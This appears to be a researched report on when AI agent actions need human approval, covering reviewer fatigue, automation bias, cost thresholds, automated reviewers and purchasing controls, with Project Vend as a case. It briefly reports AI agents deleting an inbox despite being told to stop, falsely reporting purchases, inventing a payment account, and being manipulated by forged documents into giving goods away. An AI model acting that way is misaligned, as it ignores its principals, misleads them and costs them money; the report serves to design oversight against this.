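| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who set standing rules received fewer requests but blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, they had explicitly approved 133. After adjustment, the group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its difference from the screened group was less certain.

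The 66.8% may partly reflect who was still answering. Anyone who chose "never" for private information received no requests about it, so the remaining answers came from people more willing to share. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the last row of the table counts the actions that "never" rules blocked.

The experiment is a limited test of fatigue because the session took about 11 minutes, and 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone. Overreach also wasn't always harmful. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

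There is even less evidence about how well people judge requests when organisations reduce them in other ways. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic-review mode interrupt the user, but that figure doesn't measure how well users judge the remaining requests. Nobody has yet tested YoloFS's single final review with human reviewers.

More detail on the screen doesn't help when the reviewer needs information that the system doesn't have. Alice can see that a reply promises payment on Monday, but if the finance director agreed yesterday to withhold the money and nobody recorded it, she has no reason to reject the draft. Authority also matters, because a junior clerk may notice that a payment looks odd and approve it anyway if the director asked for it.

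The guarded-commit design can send a decision to someone who is allowed to refuse, but its tests did not measure whether managers make better decisions than clerks.

### Do professionals do better?

Most of these reviewers were judging invented tasks outside their own work, so experts might do better. Research on automation bias gives some idea of how much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Unlike approval fatigue, in which reviewers stop reading, automation bias can affect reviewers who read everything.

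Experience helps reviewers catch mistakes, but even very experienced reviewers can miss more than half of them. The clearest evidence comes from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

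Training people to use AI may not be enough either. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared AI-trained doctors who received some wrong advice from a language model with others whose advice contained no errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given some wrong advice scored 14 percentage points lower, although they were free to ignore the model. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors would do better without it.

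Other results are milder. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias at a rate of about 7% and improved performance overall with AI support. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though the experiment may have had too few cases to detect a difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy case, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's.

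Experiments seem to find less automation bias when the task resembles the participants' own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting the bias had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Among the studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. The survey suggests that many of the other participants had little incentive to check.

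*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, also gives some reassurance. It compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors in the reports, so the trial can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

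In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help.

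Withholding doubtful advice is another possible remedy. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm overall but more missed problems (false negatives). An approval screen could have the same weakness if reviewers assume that a draft without a warning is safe.

### What carries over to a finance clerk or support lead

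None of these experiments took place in an accounts department or a support team. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a rule-based protocol for how people and AI should work together. Until someone measures how well clerks and support leads catch mistakes, a company has to judge how far the existing results apply to them.

Expertise should help. A clerk knows the company's rules and regular suppliers, whereas the volunteers with the conventional prompt did not see the rule they were supposed to enforce, so 55% is probably too high an estimate for a familiar type of mistake. Familiarity helps less with report.csv, because a clerk can know the auditor without knowing what the agent put in the file.

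A support lead is in a similar position. Anyone who handles refunds every day can see when a reply promises more than company policy allows. But the lead may have to open another system to check whether the customer returned the goods, and the evidence on effort suggests that many leads won't do so. Putting the return record next to the draft would make this check much easier.

Higher stakes have mixed effects. The volunteers lost nothing by approving a bad proposal, while a clerk may have to explain a wrong payment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% of respondents said they watched an agent more closely when the task was important or risky. But the clerk also has a payment deadline, and several of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said deadlines made them read less.

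Reviewers probably catch fewer mistakes as they see more correct drafts. The radiologists began to follow bad suggestions after only ten good ones. The volunteers made just 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, whereas a clerk might approve forty drafts a day for a year, almost all of them correct.

Half of the proposals in the approval-screen study were unsafe, which may be its largest difference from office work. If only 10 of every 1,000 drafts broke a rule and the study's rates stayed the same, reviewers using the conventional prompt would approve five or six of the bad drafts and wrongly reject about 82 of the 990 good ones. With CCL, they would approve two or three bad drafts and wrongly reject about 140 good ones. CCL would therefore stop about three more bad drafts but hold up nearly 60 more good ones.

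The rates would probably change. People who almost never see a bad draft are likely to reject fewer good ones and miss more bad ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, the fading of attention through repetition, to become the main risk when violations are rare. A company can measure this by occasionally adding faulty drafts to the queue, with sending switched off for them, and counting how many its reviewers approve.

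## Which actions need a person, and where should the threshold sit?

To decide which actions need a person, a company has to compare the harm that review prevents with the money spent on it and the good work that reviewers hold up by mistake. If a bad draft does enough damage, a reviewer can be worth paying for even after missing half of them. Review can be a waste of money when the agent only schedules meetings, even if the reviewer catches nearly every bad draft.

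### A rule with numbers in it

Reviewing a type of action pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the average loss that review prevents, where p is the chance that an action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and L is the loss from a wrong action that goes through. The right side is the average cost of review, where c is the cost of the reviewer's time, f is the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses, and B is the loss from each of these refusals, for example because someone has to redo a draft or a customer waits another day.

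The approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues gives values for d, f and the review time. The table compares their plainest screen, the conventional prompt, with their richest, CCL.

| | Conventional prompt | CCL | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an action is wrong (p) | 1% | 1% | Assumption |
| Wrong actions stopped (d) | 45.0% | 75.8% | Measurement |
| Good actions refused (f) | 8.3% | 14.2% | Measurement |
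| Value lost per refusal (B) | $20 | $20 | Assumption |
| Reviewer's time (c) | $0.27 | $0.55 | Measured 16.3 and 33.2 seconds, assumed wage of $60 an hour |
| Total cost per action | $1.92 | $3.36 | Calculation |
| Break-even loss | $427 | $443 | Calculation |
| Net gain per action if a mistake costs $5,000 | $20.58 | $34.56 | Calculation |

With CCL, for example, review costs $0.55 + 0.99 × 0.142 × $20, or about $3.36 per action. It stops a wrong action in 0.01 × 0.758 of cases, or about once every 132 actions. To break even, review must save at least 132 × $3.36, or about $443, per wrong action it stops.

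The two break-even losses are close because CCL stops more bad actions but also takes longer and leads to more refusals. The richer screen is the better choice when a mistake costs more than about $466, and at $5,000 it gains about $14 more per action.

The calculation also assumes that the study's rates hold when only 1% of the work is wrong, though reviewers would probably behave differently when bad drafts are rare. The results are therefore a starting point for a company's own measurements.

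Refusals make up most of the cost. With CCL, the reviewer's time costs 55 cents per action and refusals cost $2.81. If reviewers refused only 1% of good actions, the break-even loss would fall to about $100 with either screen. Letting reviewers correct a draft instead of rejecting it helps reduce that cost. When Alice changes Friday to Monday, the supplier still gets a reply that day, whereas a rejection would send the task back to the agent.

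The agent's error rate matters just as much. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, the break-even loss rises to about $4,300 with the conventional prompt and $4,460 with CCL. A more accurate agent therefore needs less review, provided someone has measured its accuracy.

L is the loss that remains after the company has recovered what it can, so it may differ a lot from the amount shown on the screen. If a supplier allows free cancellation until the next morning, a mistaken $5,000 order costs little as long as someone notices it that afternoon. A change to a supplier's bank details moves no money, but every later payment may go to the wrong account. The formula uses average losses, so a company that couldn't survive a single $1 million mistake should review any action that could cause one, even if the average loss looks small.

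### When there are more actions than reviewers

Suppose agents propose 2,000 actions a day and people review every one with CCL. At 33.2 seconds each, the reviews take about 18.4 hours, enough to occupy three people for about six hours each. Reviewing them with the conventional prompt takes about nine hours. The study's sessions were short, so it is unclear whether anyone could keep up that pace and accuracy all day.

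If the company has only four hours of reviewer time, it can review about 430 of the 2,000 actions. It should choose those where a minute of review prevents the largest loss, and its threshold will probably be well above $443. The reviewer's wage then understates the cost of a review, because a minute spent on a harmless draft can't be spent on a riskier one.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company through such a shortage. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

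The company relied mainly on software to close the gap. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without writing anything roughly doubled. Reviewers can read carefully and still approve without comment, so this doesn't prove that they stopped looking.

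The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of merged changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing reviews may have caught little, or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures don't detect hidden defects or code that becomes hard to maintain.

It is also only one company, with generous budgets and many new projects, and developers can usually reverse a bad merge. An accounts department that cut back its reviews in the same way would have more trouble reversing a bad payment. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without a person.

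### Limits and samples

The simplest way to review fewer actions is to set a fixed limit and have software release anything below it. With the numbers above, a company might set the limit near $430. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies adopting agents, points out that ordinary code can enforce many checkpoints without a person. Code also applies a limit consistently, because it isn't affected by fatigue.

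A monetary limit misses many actions that can do harm without spending money. The playbook therefore recommends a register of consequential actions, including those with legal, security or reputational effects as well as financial ones. For each action, the register records why it matters, whether it is reversible, what checkpoint applies and who approves it. A change of bank details would go on the register even though it moves no money. The playbook also advises companies to give a new agent narrow permissions and widen them only when evidence supports it.

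A company can get such evidence by sampling, which means having a person check a random selection of the agent's work. Checking one draft in ten before it goes out stops only about a tenth of the mistakes that full review would stop, so sampling is mainly useful for estimating p.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, proposes a rule for when to stop reviewing altogether. A company should first choose q, the error rate below which it would accept unreviewed work, and then stop reviewing after roughly 3/q audits in a row without a mistake. The rule uses 3 because, if the true error rate were q, the chance of n clean audits in a row would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n is 3/q.

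The company can get q from the break-even formula. With CCL and a loss of $500 per mistake, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.9%, so the company needs about 340 clean audits. With a loss of $5,000, the rate is about 0.09% and the company needs about 3,400. Most companies will not collect that many for one type of large payment, so they will have to keep reviewing those payments. The calculation assumes that an audit catches every mistake, which requires a much more careful check than a 33-second approval. The count should start again if the company changes the model.

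A wrong estimate of the error rate can do damage. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, 30% of the drafts contained mistakes. When reviewers were told the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one check of the underlying figures, and no brief reached the client with a wrong figure. When they were told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no check, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Reviewers given the false rate spent 21 fewer minutes checking each draft, but later corrections took an average of 135 minutes.

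The reviewers' prompt specified these costs, so clerks might react less strongly. Still, a manager who tells the team that the agent is "almost always right" should have audits to support the claim. The study also cites evidence that planted mistakes can be easier to find than natural ones, so a company that tests its reviewers with planted mistakes may get too favourable a value for d.

### Reusing decisions and writing rules

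The guarded-commit design lets software reuse an earlier decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 past decisions to see how much review this would save. The decisions came from reviews of agent-written code, corrections to machine-translated Wikipedia articles, and responses to a writing assistant's suggestions. The software reused a decision only when the relevant inputs matched exactly. For a translation, the source passage, language pair and policy version all had to match.

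The researchers then added rules that let low-risk items skip review. The last column shows how often the person in the original record decided differently from the software.

| Type of work | Decisions | Reviews skipped by reuse alone | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement among skipped cases, reuse and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
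| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | About 38% |

The rule for code worked well because it was narrow. It let only documentation changes that had passed other checks skip review, and it accounted for most of the skipped reviews, with hardly any disagreement.

The translation rule did badly. It released short passages on low-risk subjects without human review if the software found the right terminology and structure. This raised the share of skipped reviews by 8.21 percentage points and the share of disagreements by 5.20 points, so people had decided differently in about 63% of the cases the rule skipped. In some, they had smoothed awkward phrasing or moved words around, which the automatic checks didn't cover.

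A disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake, since an editor may rewrite a correct sentence out of taste, and nobody assessed whether the unedited translations would have harmed readers. But the replay shows that a sensible-looking rule can skip the very cases that people want to change. A company can run the same test on its own past approvals before it switches a rule on.

The replay also suggests that exact reuse will save little time in work where identical cases are rare. In accounting, an exact match can be a warning sign, because a payment with the same supplier, amount and reference as last week's may be a duplicate.

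The people who use an agent can also write its rules, but in Yan's test of August 2026 those who did so blocked less overreach, because they mostly chose "ask" and then approved the agent's requests. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action without stopping a required one, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants didn't know "never" would work this well when they set the rule, so "ask" may have seemed the safe choice.

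The rules didn't clearly save time either. People spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to set up the rules, compared with 142 seconds when they decided on every action, a difference that could be due to chance. The savings would probably grow over a longer period because people set the rules only once. Yan suggests showing users which actions a rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules based on past decisions, such as "allow messages to this recipient".

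Software also has to identify which rule applies. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools into categories based on their descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools outside it. The participants' results didn't depend on this program, because Yan had set the categories for the simulated day by hand.

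### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a second model that examines an action before it runs and decides, in place of a person, whether to approve it. Using one doesn't have to give the agent any new powers. According to OpenAI's Auto-review documentation, the main agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stays inside the same restricted environment when an automated reviewer replaces the person.

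Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can open files before it decides whether to block an action, since a script's contents determine whether running it is destructive. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. Many actions never reach it because fixed lists or a sandbox already cover them. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user.

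Gomes and McPeak tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled cases from the company's own work and on dangerous cases they made up. They ran the same case repeatedly and took changing verdicts as a sign that the policy was unclear. But they don't report how many dangerous actions the reviewer let through, so we can't tell from the 4% block rate whether it blocks the right actions.

Claude Code has a similar reviewer, auto mode, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents as a remedy for approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for computer commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed.

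Anthropic says that research by its own staff and several outside parties suggests auto mode is safer than the way typical users handle permission requests. This is the company's account of its own product, and it compares auto mode with developers who click through requests, not with a careful reviewer who has enough time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds one customer's own count, in which about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal.

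According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide, auto mode had replaced asking before each action as the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026. Sessions that run through Anthropic's developer kit still start in manual mode.

*Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), from the technology site Doolpa, reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of safe actions and allowed 17% of risky ones in performance tests. With these rates, the same assumptions for p and B, and no computing costs, the break-even loss would be about $10. Automated review would then be worthwhile for many actions that don't justify a person's time.

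However, these are secondhand figures from coding, and a model that detects dangerous commands may miss a reply that promises payment on the wrong day. A 17% miss rate also lets through about one risky action in six. If such an action could cost $5,000 or more, adding a person may still be worth the expense, especially if that person has information that the model lacks.

Approval rates are even less informative than block rates, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that went beyond the sandbox in a sample of its own staff's work from March 2026. The company reasonably treats this as a measure of convenience and tests safety separately.

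Yan also cites a stress test that used deliberately ambiguous user instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The World Economic Forum's playbook advises against relying on AI oversight alone at any critical boundary. A sensible order is to apply fixed limits first, then the automated reviewer, and then a person for actions where a miss could cause serious harm. Claude Code already applies most of its fixed permission rules before the automated reviewer sees an action.

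### Approving each action or watching and intervening

Some people want a human to approve each consequential action. Others would let the agent act within limits while people monitor the results and step in when something goes wrong.

The best argument for requiring approval is that intervention can come too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. If the software had enforced approval, no message would have been deleted until she agreed. The experiments also provide some support for approval, because reviewers who judged each action stopped many that would otherwise have gone ahead.

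Supporters of monitoring reply that these experiments were short and that approval gets worse with volume. This view fits the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted and the many Claude Code users who bypassed permission requests. The World Economic Forum warns that agents may act faster than people can review, and that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine clicks. It suggests rotating approvers and regularly testing them on cases with known answers. Monitoring also lets a person see a whole sequence of actions, which may reveal a problem that no single request would show. Anthropic found that experienced users approve more automatically but interrupt more often, which suggests that some people already work this way.

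TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues for monitoring with two examples. In the first, an agent repairs a network at 2 a.m. within fixed limits, and in the morning a person reads a full account of its changes. In the second, an agent makes the same repair and three broader changes that nobody flagged, and the person reading the incomplete logs assumes all is well. So even this argument for monitoring depends on tight permissions and complete records.

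Much of the disagreement comes from how long a company has between an action and the harm it causes. In the formula, d for monitoring is the share of wrong actions that someone notices and stops before they do damage. If on Thursday the agent adds an invoice to Monday's payment run, the finance team has days to remove it, and d could be high. For emails the agent sends directly to customers, d is close to zero, however good the monitoring is.

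A company can sometimes create this time. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. An outgoing email could wait ten minutes in the same way, though this helps only if someone is looking.

No experiment seems to have compared approval with monitoring on the same business tasks, so neither side can show that its method leads to smaller losses. The evidence favours approval for actions that are hard to reverse and cost more than the break-even loss, and monitoring for frequent actions that someone can still correct. The World Economic Forum recommends a similar mix, with human review concentrated on consequential actions and a named person able to pause the agent, withdraw its access and reverse its work without delay.

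### What official texts ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that answers suppliers usually isn't covered. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Apart from a two-person check for some biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require separate approval for each action, so oversight can take the form of approval or monitoring.

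These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) deals with agents directly, but it is voluntary. It recommends that organisations define significant checkpoints where a person must give approval, which is closer to approving each consequential action. According to the World Economic Forum, its expectations also vary by setting, particularly where no single party controls identity, authorization and oversight. Such a setting could arise when a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent and the two companies have different approval rules. Neither Article 14 nor the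 Singapore framework sets a monetary threshold, so each company has to choose its own.

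## How do the controls work in purchasing?

Many companies already set monetary limits for purchasing, partly because a purchase commits them twice, first when the order creates a debt to the supplier and again when the payment settles it. An agent that can send orders can leave the company owing money even if it has no access to the bank account.

### From the request to the payment

Suppose a warehouse needs 40 barcode scanners, and an approved supplier sells them at $180 each, or $7,200 in total.

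| Step | What the agent may prepare | What takes effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Need | A description of what the warehouse wants, checked against stock | Nothing yet | Time-limited access to the stock records |
| 2. Supplier choice | A comparison of quotes from approved suppliers | Requests for quotes go out, which normally doesn't oblige the company to buy | Gated send for anything except a standard request |
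| 3. Requisition, an internal request to spend | The complete request, with the chosen quote attached | The company sets aside $7,200 of the budget | Staged draft, then the budget holder's approval |
| 4. Purchase order | The order, filled in from the requisition | The order reaches the supplier and can bind the company | Approval gate: the ordering system sends only what the budget holder approved |
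| 5. Receipt | A list of the goods to expect | A warehouse worker records what arrived | Human-commit step |
| 6. Three-way match | An explanation of any difference | The software clears the invoice for payment | Automatic check, with a person deciding on differences |
| 7. Payment | A payment proposal | Money leaves the account | Human-commit step |

The legal commitment comes at step 4. A purchase order is usually an offer, which becomes a contract when the supplier accepts it, for instance by confirming the order. The details depend on local law and on any existing agreement between the two companies. If a clerk refuses to release the $7,200 once there is a contract, the company still owes the money and may also owe damages, so a control on payments alone comes too late.

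### What a three-way match can catch

A three-way match compares the purchase order, the receipt and the supplier's invoice before the company pays. If the company ordered 40 scanners at $180 each and the warehouse counted 38, but the supplier billed for 40, the invoice is $360 too high. The software holds the invoice, and the agent can draft an email asking for the two missing scanners or a corrected bill. Companies often allow a small tolerance so that a few dollars of freight don't stop a payment.

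The comparison is useful only if the documents come from different sources. If the agent writes the order and also records the receipt, two of the three documents may contain the same mistake. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to a purchasing agent called Vendo. Vendo noted that it had bought items when it hadn't. A receipt from someone who had counted the boxes would have exposed the error.

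A match also doesn't show that the company needed the goods. Andon Labs, the start-up behind Vendo, has another agent, Mona, running a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. If the supplier delivers 120 eggs and bills for 120, all three documents agree. To catch the mistake, someone who knows the kitchen would have to see the requisition before the order goes out.

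### Who can approve how much

An authority table shows who must approve an order of a given size. The amounts here are illustrative, and a company can work out its own from the cost of review and the likely loss from a mistake.

| Order | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Catalogue order under $1,000 | Nobody: the ordering system sends it automatically |
| Any other order up to $10,000 | The budget holder |
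| Order above $10,000 | Two people |

A catalogue order is for an item the company has already chosen, from an approved supplier at an agreed price. The scanners cost $7,200, so they need the budget holder's approval.

Ordinary purchasing software can already enforce limits like these. Amazon Business, Amazon's service for companies, lets an administrator require approval above a set amount, and approvers can edit an order or delegate the decision. Only one person has to approve at each level, according to Amazon Business, so a two-person rule needs two levels. The company also has to prevent the two approvers from delegating to the same colleague.

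### Twelve orders for $900

Suppose the agent places twelve catalogue orders for $900 each with one supplier in a month. Each is under $1,000, so the ordering system sends all twelve without human approval. Together they come to $10,800, and two people would have had to approve a single order for that amount.

This can happen without anyone trying to avoid the limit. An agent may reorder whenever it notices something running low. PYMNTS reported that Mona placed ten separate orders with a supplier of disposables in 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees. The loss was small, but a check on individual orders would not have detected the pattern.

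A cumulative limit adds each new order to the total already ordered from the same supplier. The company might let automatic orders go out only while

orders in the past 30 days + new order ≤ $3,000

and apply the $10,000 limit to the running total too. The twelve orders would then go through as follows:

| Order | Running total | Single-order limit | With the cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | $900 to $2,700 | Automatic | Automatic |
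| 4th to 11th | $3,600 to $9,900 | Automatic | Budget holder |
| 12th | $10,800 | Automatic | Two people |

The 30-day period should run back from the date of each new order. If the count restarted on the first of the month, the agent could order $2,700 of goods on the 31st and the same again the next day. The ordering system should keep the total, because several agents may buy from one supplier. It also has to check the total and add the new order in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both find a total of $1,800, each add a $900 order, and bring the total to $3,600 without anyone's approval.

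A limit for each supplier doesn't catch a purchase that the agent splits among twelve suppliers. A second limit for each budget or type of goods would catch many such purchases, though it would also send some unrelated orders to the budget holder.

The US government applies a limit of this kind to its own staff. A micro-purchase is a small purchase that officials can make under simplified procedures, preferably with a government charge card. GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025), a bulletin from the government's card programme, gives the threshold as $15,000. It was $10,000 until October 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). Different limits apply to some categories, such as construction and certain services, and agencies can set lower limits for their own cardholders.

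The official definition refers to the "aggregate amount" of an acquisition, so the total matters even if the buyer pays in parts. According to GovContractFinder, a commercial guide for contractors that still lists the old threshold, buyers cannot split purchases to stay below the limit. An official who needs $18,000 worth of laptops can't buy them as two micro-purchases of $9,000. This rule is harder to automate than a running total because someone has to judge which orders serve the same need.

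### New suppliers and changed bank details

A spending limit doesn't catch a change to a supplier's bank details, even though that change can misdirect every later payment. Adding a new supplier carries a similar risk because it allows payments to a new account. Both changes therefore need an approval gate, whatever the size of the next invoice.

When a supplier asks to change its bank account, the agent can prepare the change and list the unpaid invoices it affects. A person should then ring the supplier on a number already on file, because a fraudster who asks for the change may also supply a phone number. The payment system should hold any payment to the new account until a second person approves the change.

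The account number on a payment should come from the checked supplier record, never from text a model has written. Anthropic reported that its model Claude, while running an office shop in 2025, for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

One agent should not be able to create a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it. Suppose a misleading email convinces an agent that the organisation owes an unknown business $900. With all three permissions, the agent could add the business as a supplier, approve the bill and send the money before anyone saw any of it. If each step needs a credential held by a different person or component, the mistake has to pass another check before any money is lost.

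Splitting the work among three agents is less reliable than splitting it among people, especially if the agents run on the same model, because an email that misleads one may mislead the others. At least one of the steps should be done by a person who can check the supplier independently.

### When a changed order needs a new approval

An order can change between approval and dispatch. In the opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves a machinery purchase. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. Tsipursky argues that a material change to the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions should cancel the approval.

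The company has to decide in advance which changes are material. For the scanners, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Example | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | $180 to $195 each | Yes, unless the approval allowed for it |
| Lower price | $180 to $170 each | No, if the item and terms are the same |
| Larger quantity | 40 to 60 scanners | Yes |
| Smaller quantity | 40 to 38 scanners | No, if the unit price is the same and 38 are enough |
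| Different destination | The warehouse to another address | Yes, even at the same price |
| Different supplier or bank account | A cheaper seller | Yes |

The budget holder can avoid some repeat requests by approving a range, such as up to 40 scanners at no more than $185 each, delivered to the warehouse. The ordering system then checks that the final order falls within those limits. An order for 40 scanners at $195 each, or $7,800 in total, would need a new decision.

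The approval should also expire no later than the quote. Amazon Business holds the price and quantity for seven days while an order waits for approval, so an approval that lasted a month could release an order at a price nobody had seen. Tsipursky suggests testing the whole process with a simulated purchase in which a term changes after approval. This would show whether employees notice the change and whether the system cancels the approval.

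### Project Vend

The shop with the invented account was the start of Project Vend, an experiment that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, handed out discount codes and gave some goods away. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind.

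Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went better than the first. Claudius, the shop's AI agent, ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for each item. Its instructions now required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Customers faced higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claudius still had no payment interface, so it could only buy things through a person.

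Anthropic judges the added procedures to be among the most effective changes, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the newer models and better tools. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling, which may also have helped.

Adding a second agent as a manager was less successful. Claudius needed approval for financial decisions from a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The CEO also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite the CEO, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

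Both agents were also ready to fix a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, a contract worth about $260. They dropped the plan after an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A $1,000 limit would have allowed this contract, and a control on payments would not have stopped the agents from agreeing to it. This is a good reason to restrict automatic orders to catalogue items on agreed terms.

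The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial in the newspaper's newsroom. In the first version, a reporter had to approve each purchase. Nearly 70 journalists could talk to the agent, and some used invented stories and rules to persuade it to cut every price to zero. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then, the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.

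Approving purchases could not protect the shop's prices, because the agent set those by itself. The reporter was taking part in a test meant to provoke failures, so the odd purchases don't show what a budget holder would have allowed.

The second version had a newer model and the CEO agent. It started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 without approval, so twelve orders at the limit would have used $960. It refused special requests for a while, but forged company documents eventually led both agents to make everything free again.

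### Buying with fewer approvals in 2026

Andon Labs says its agents have improved a great deal. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that he doubted humans could run the vending machine much better, but he gave no figures to support this. In the Fortune test, Vendo rejected a forged letter asking it to treat a request as official. However, it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods barely arrived in time.

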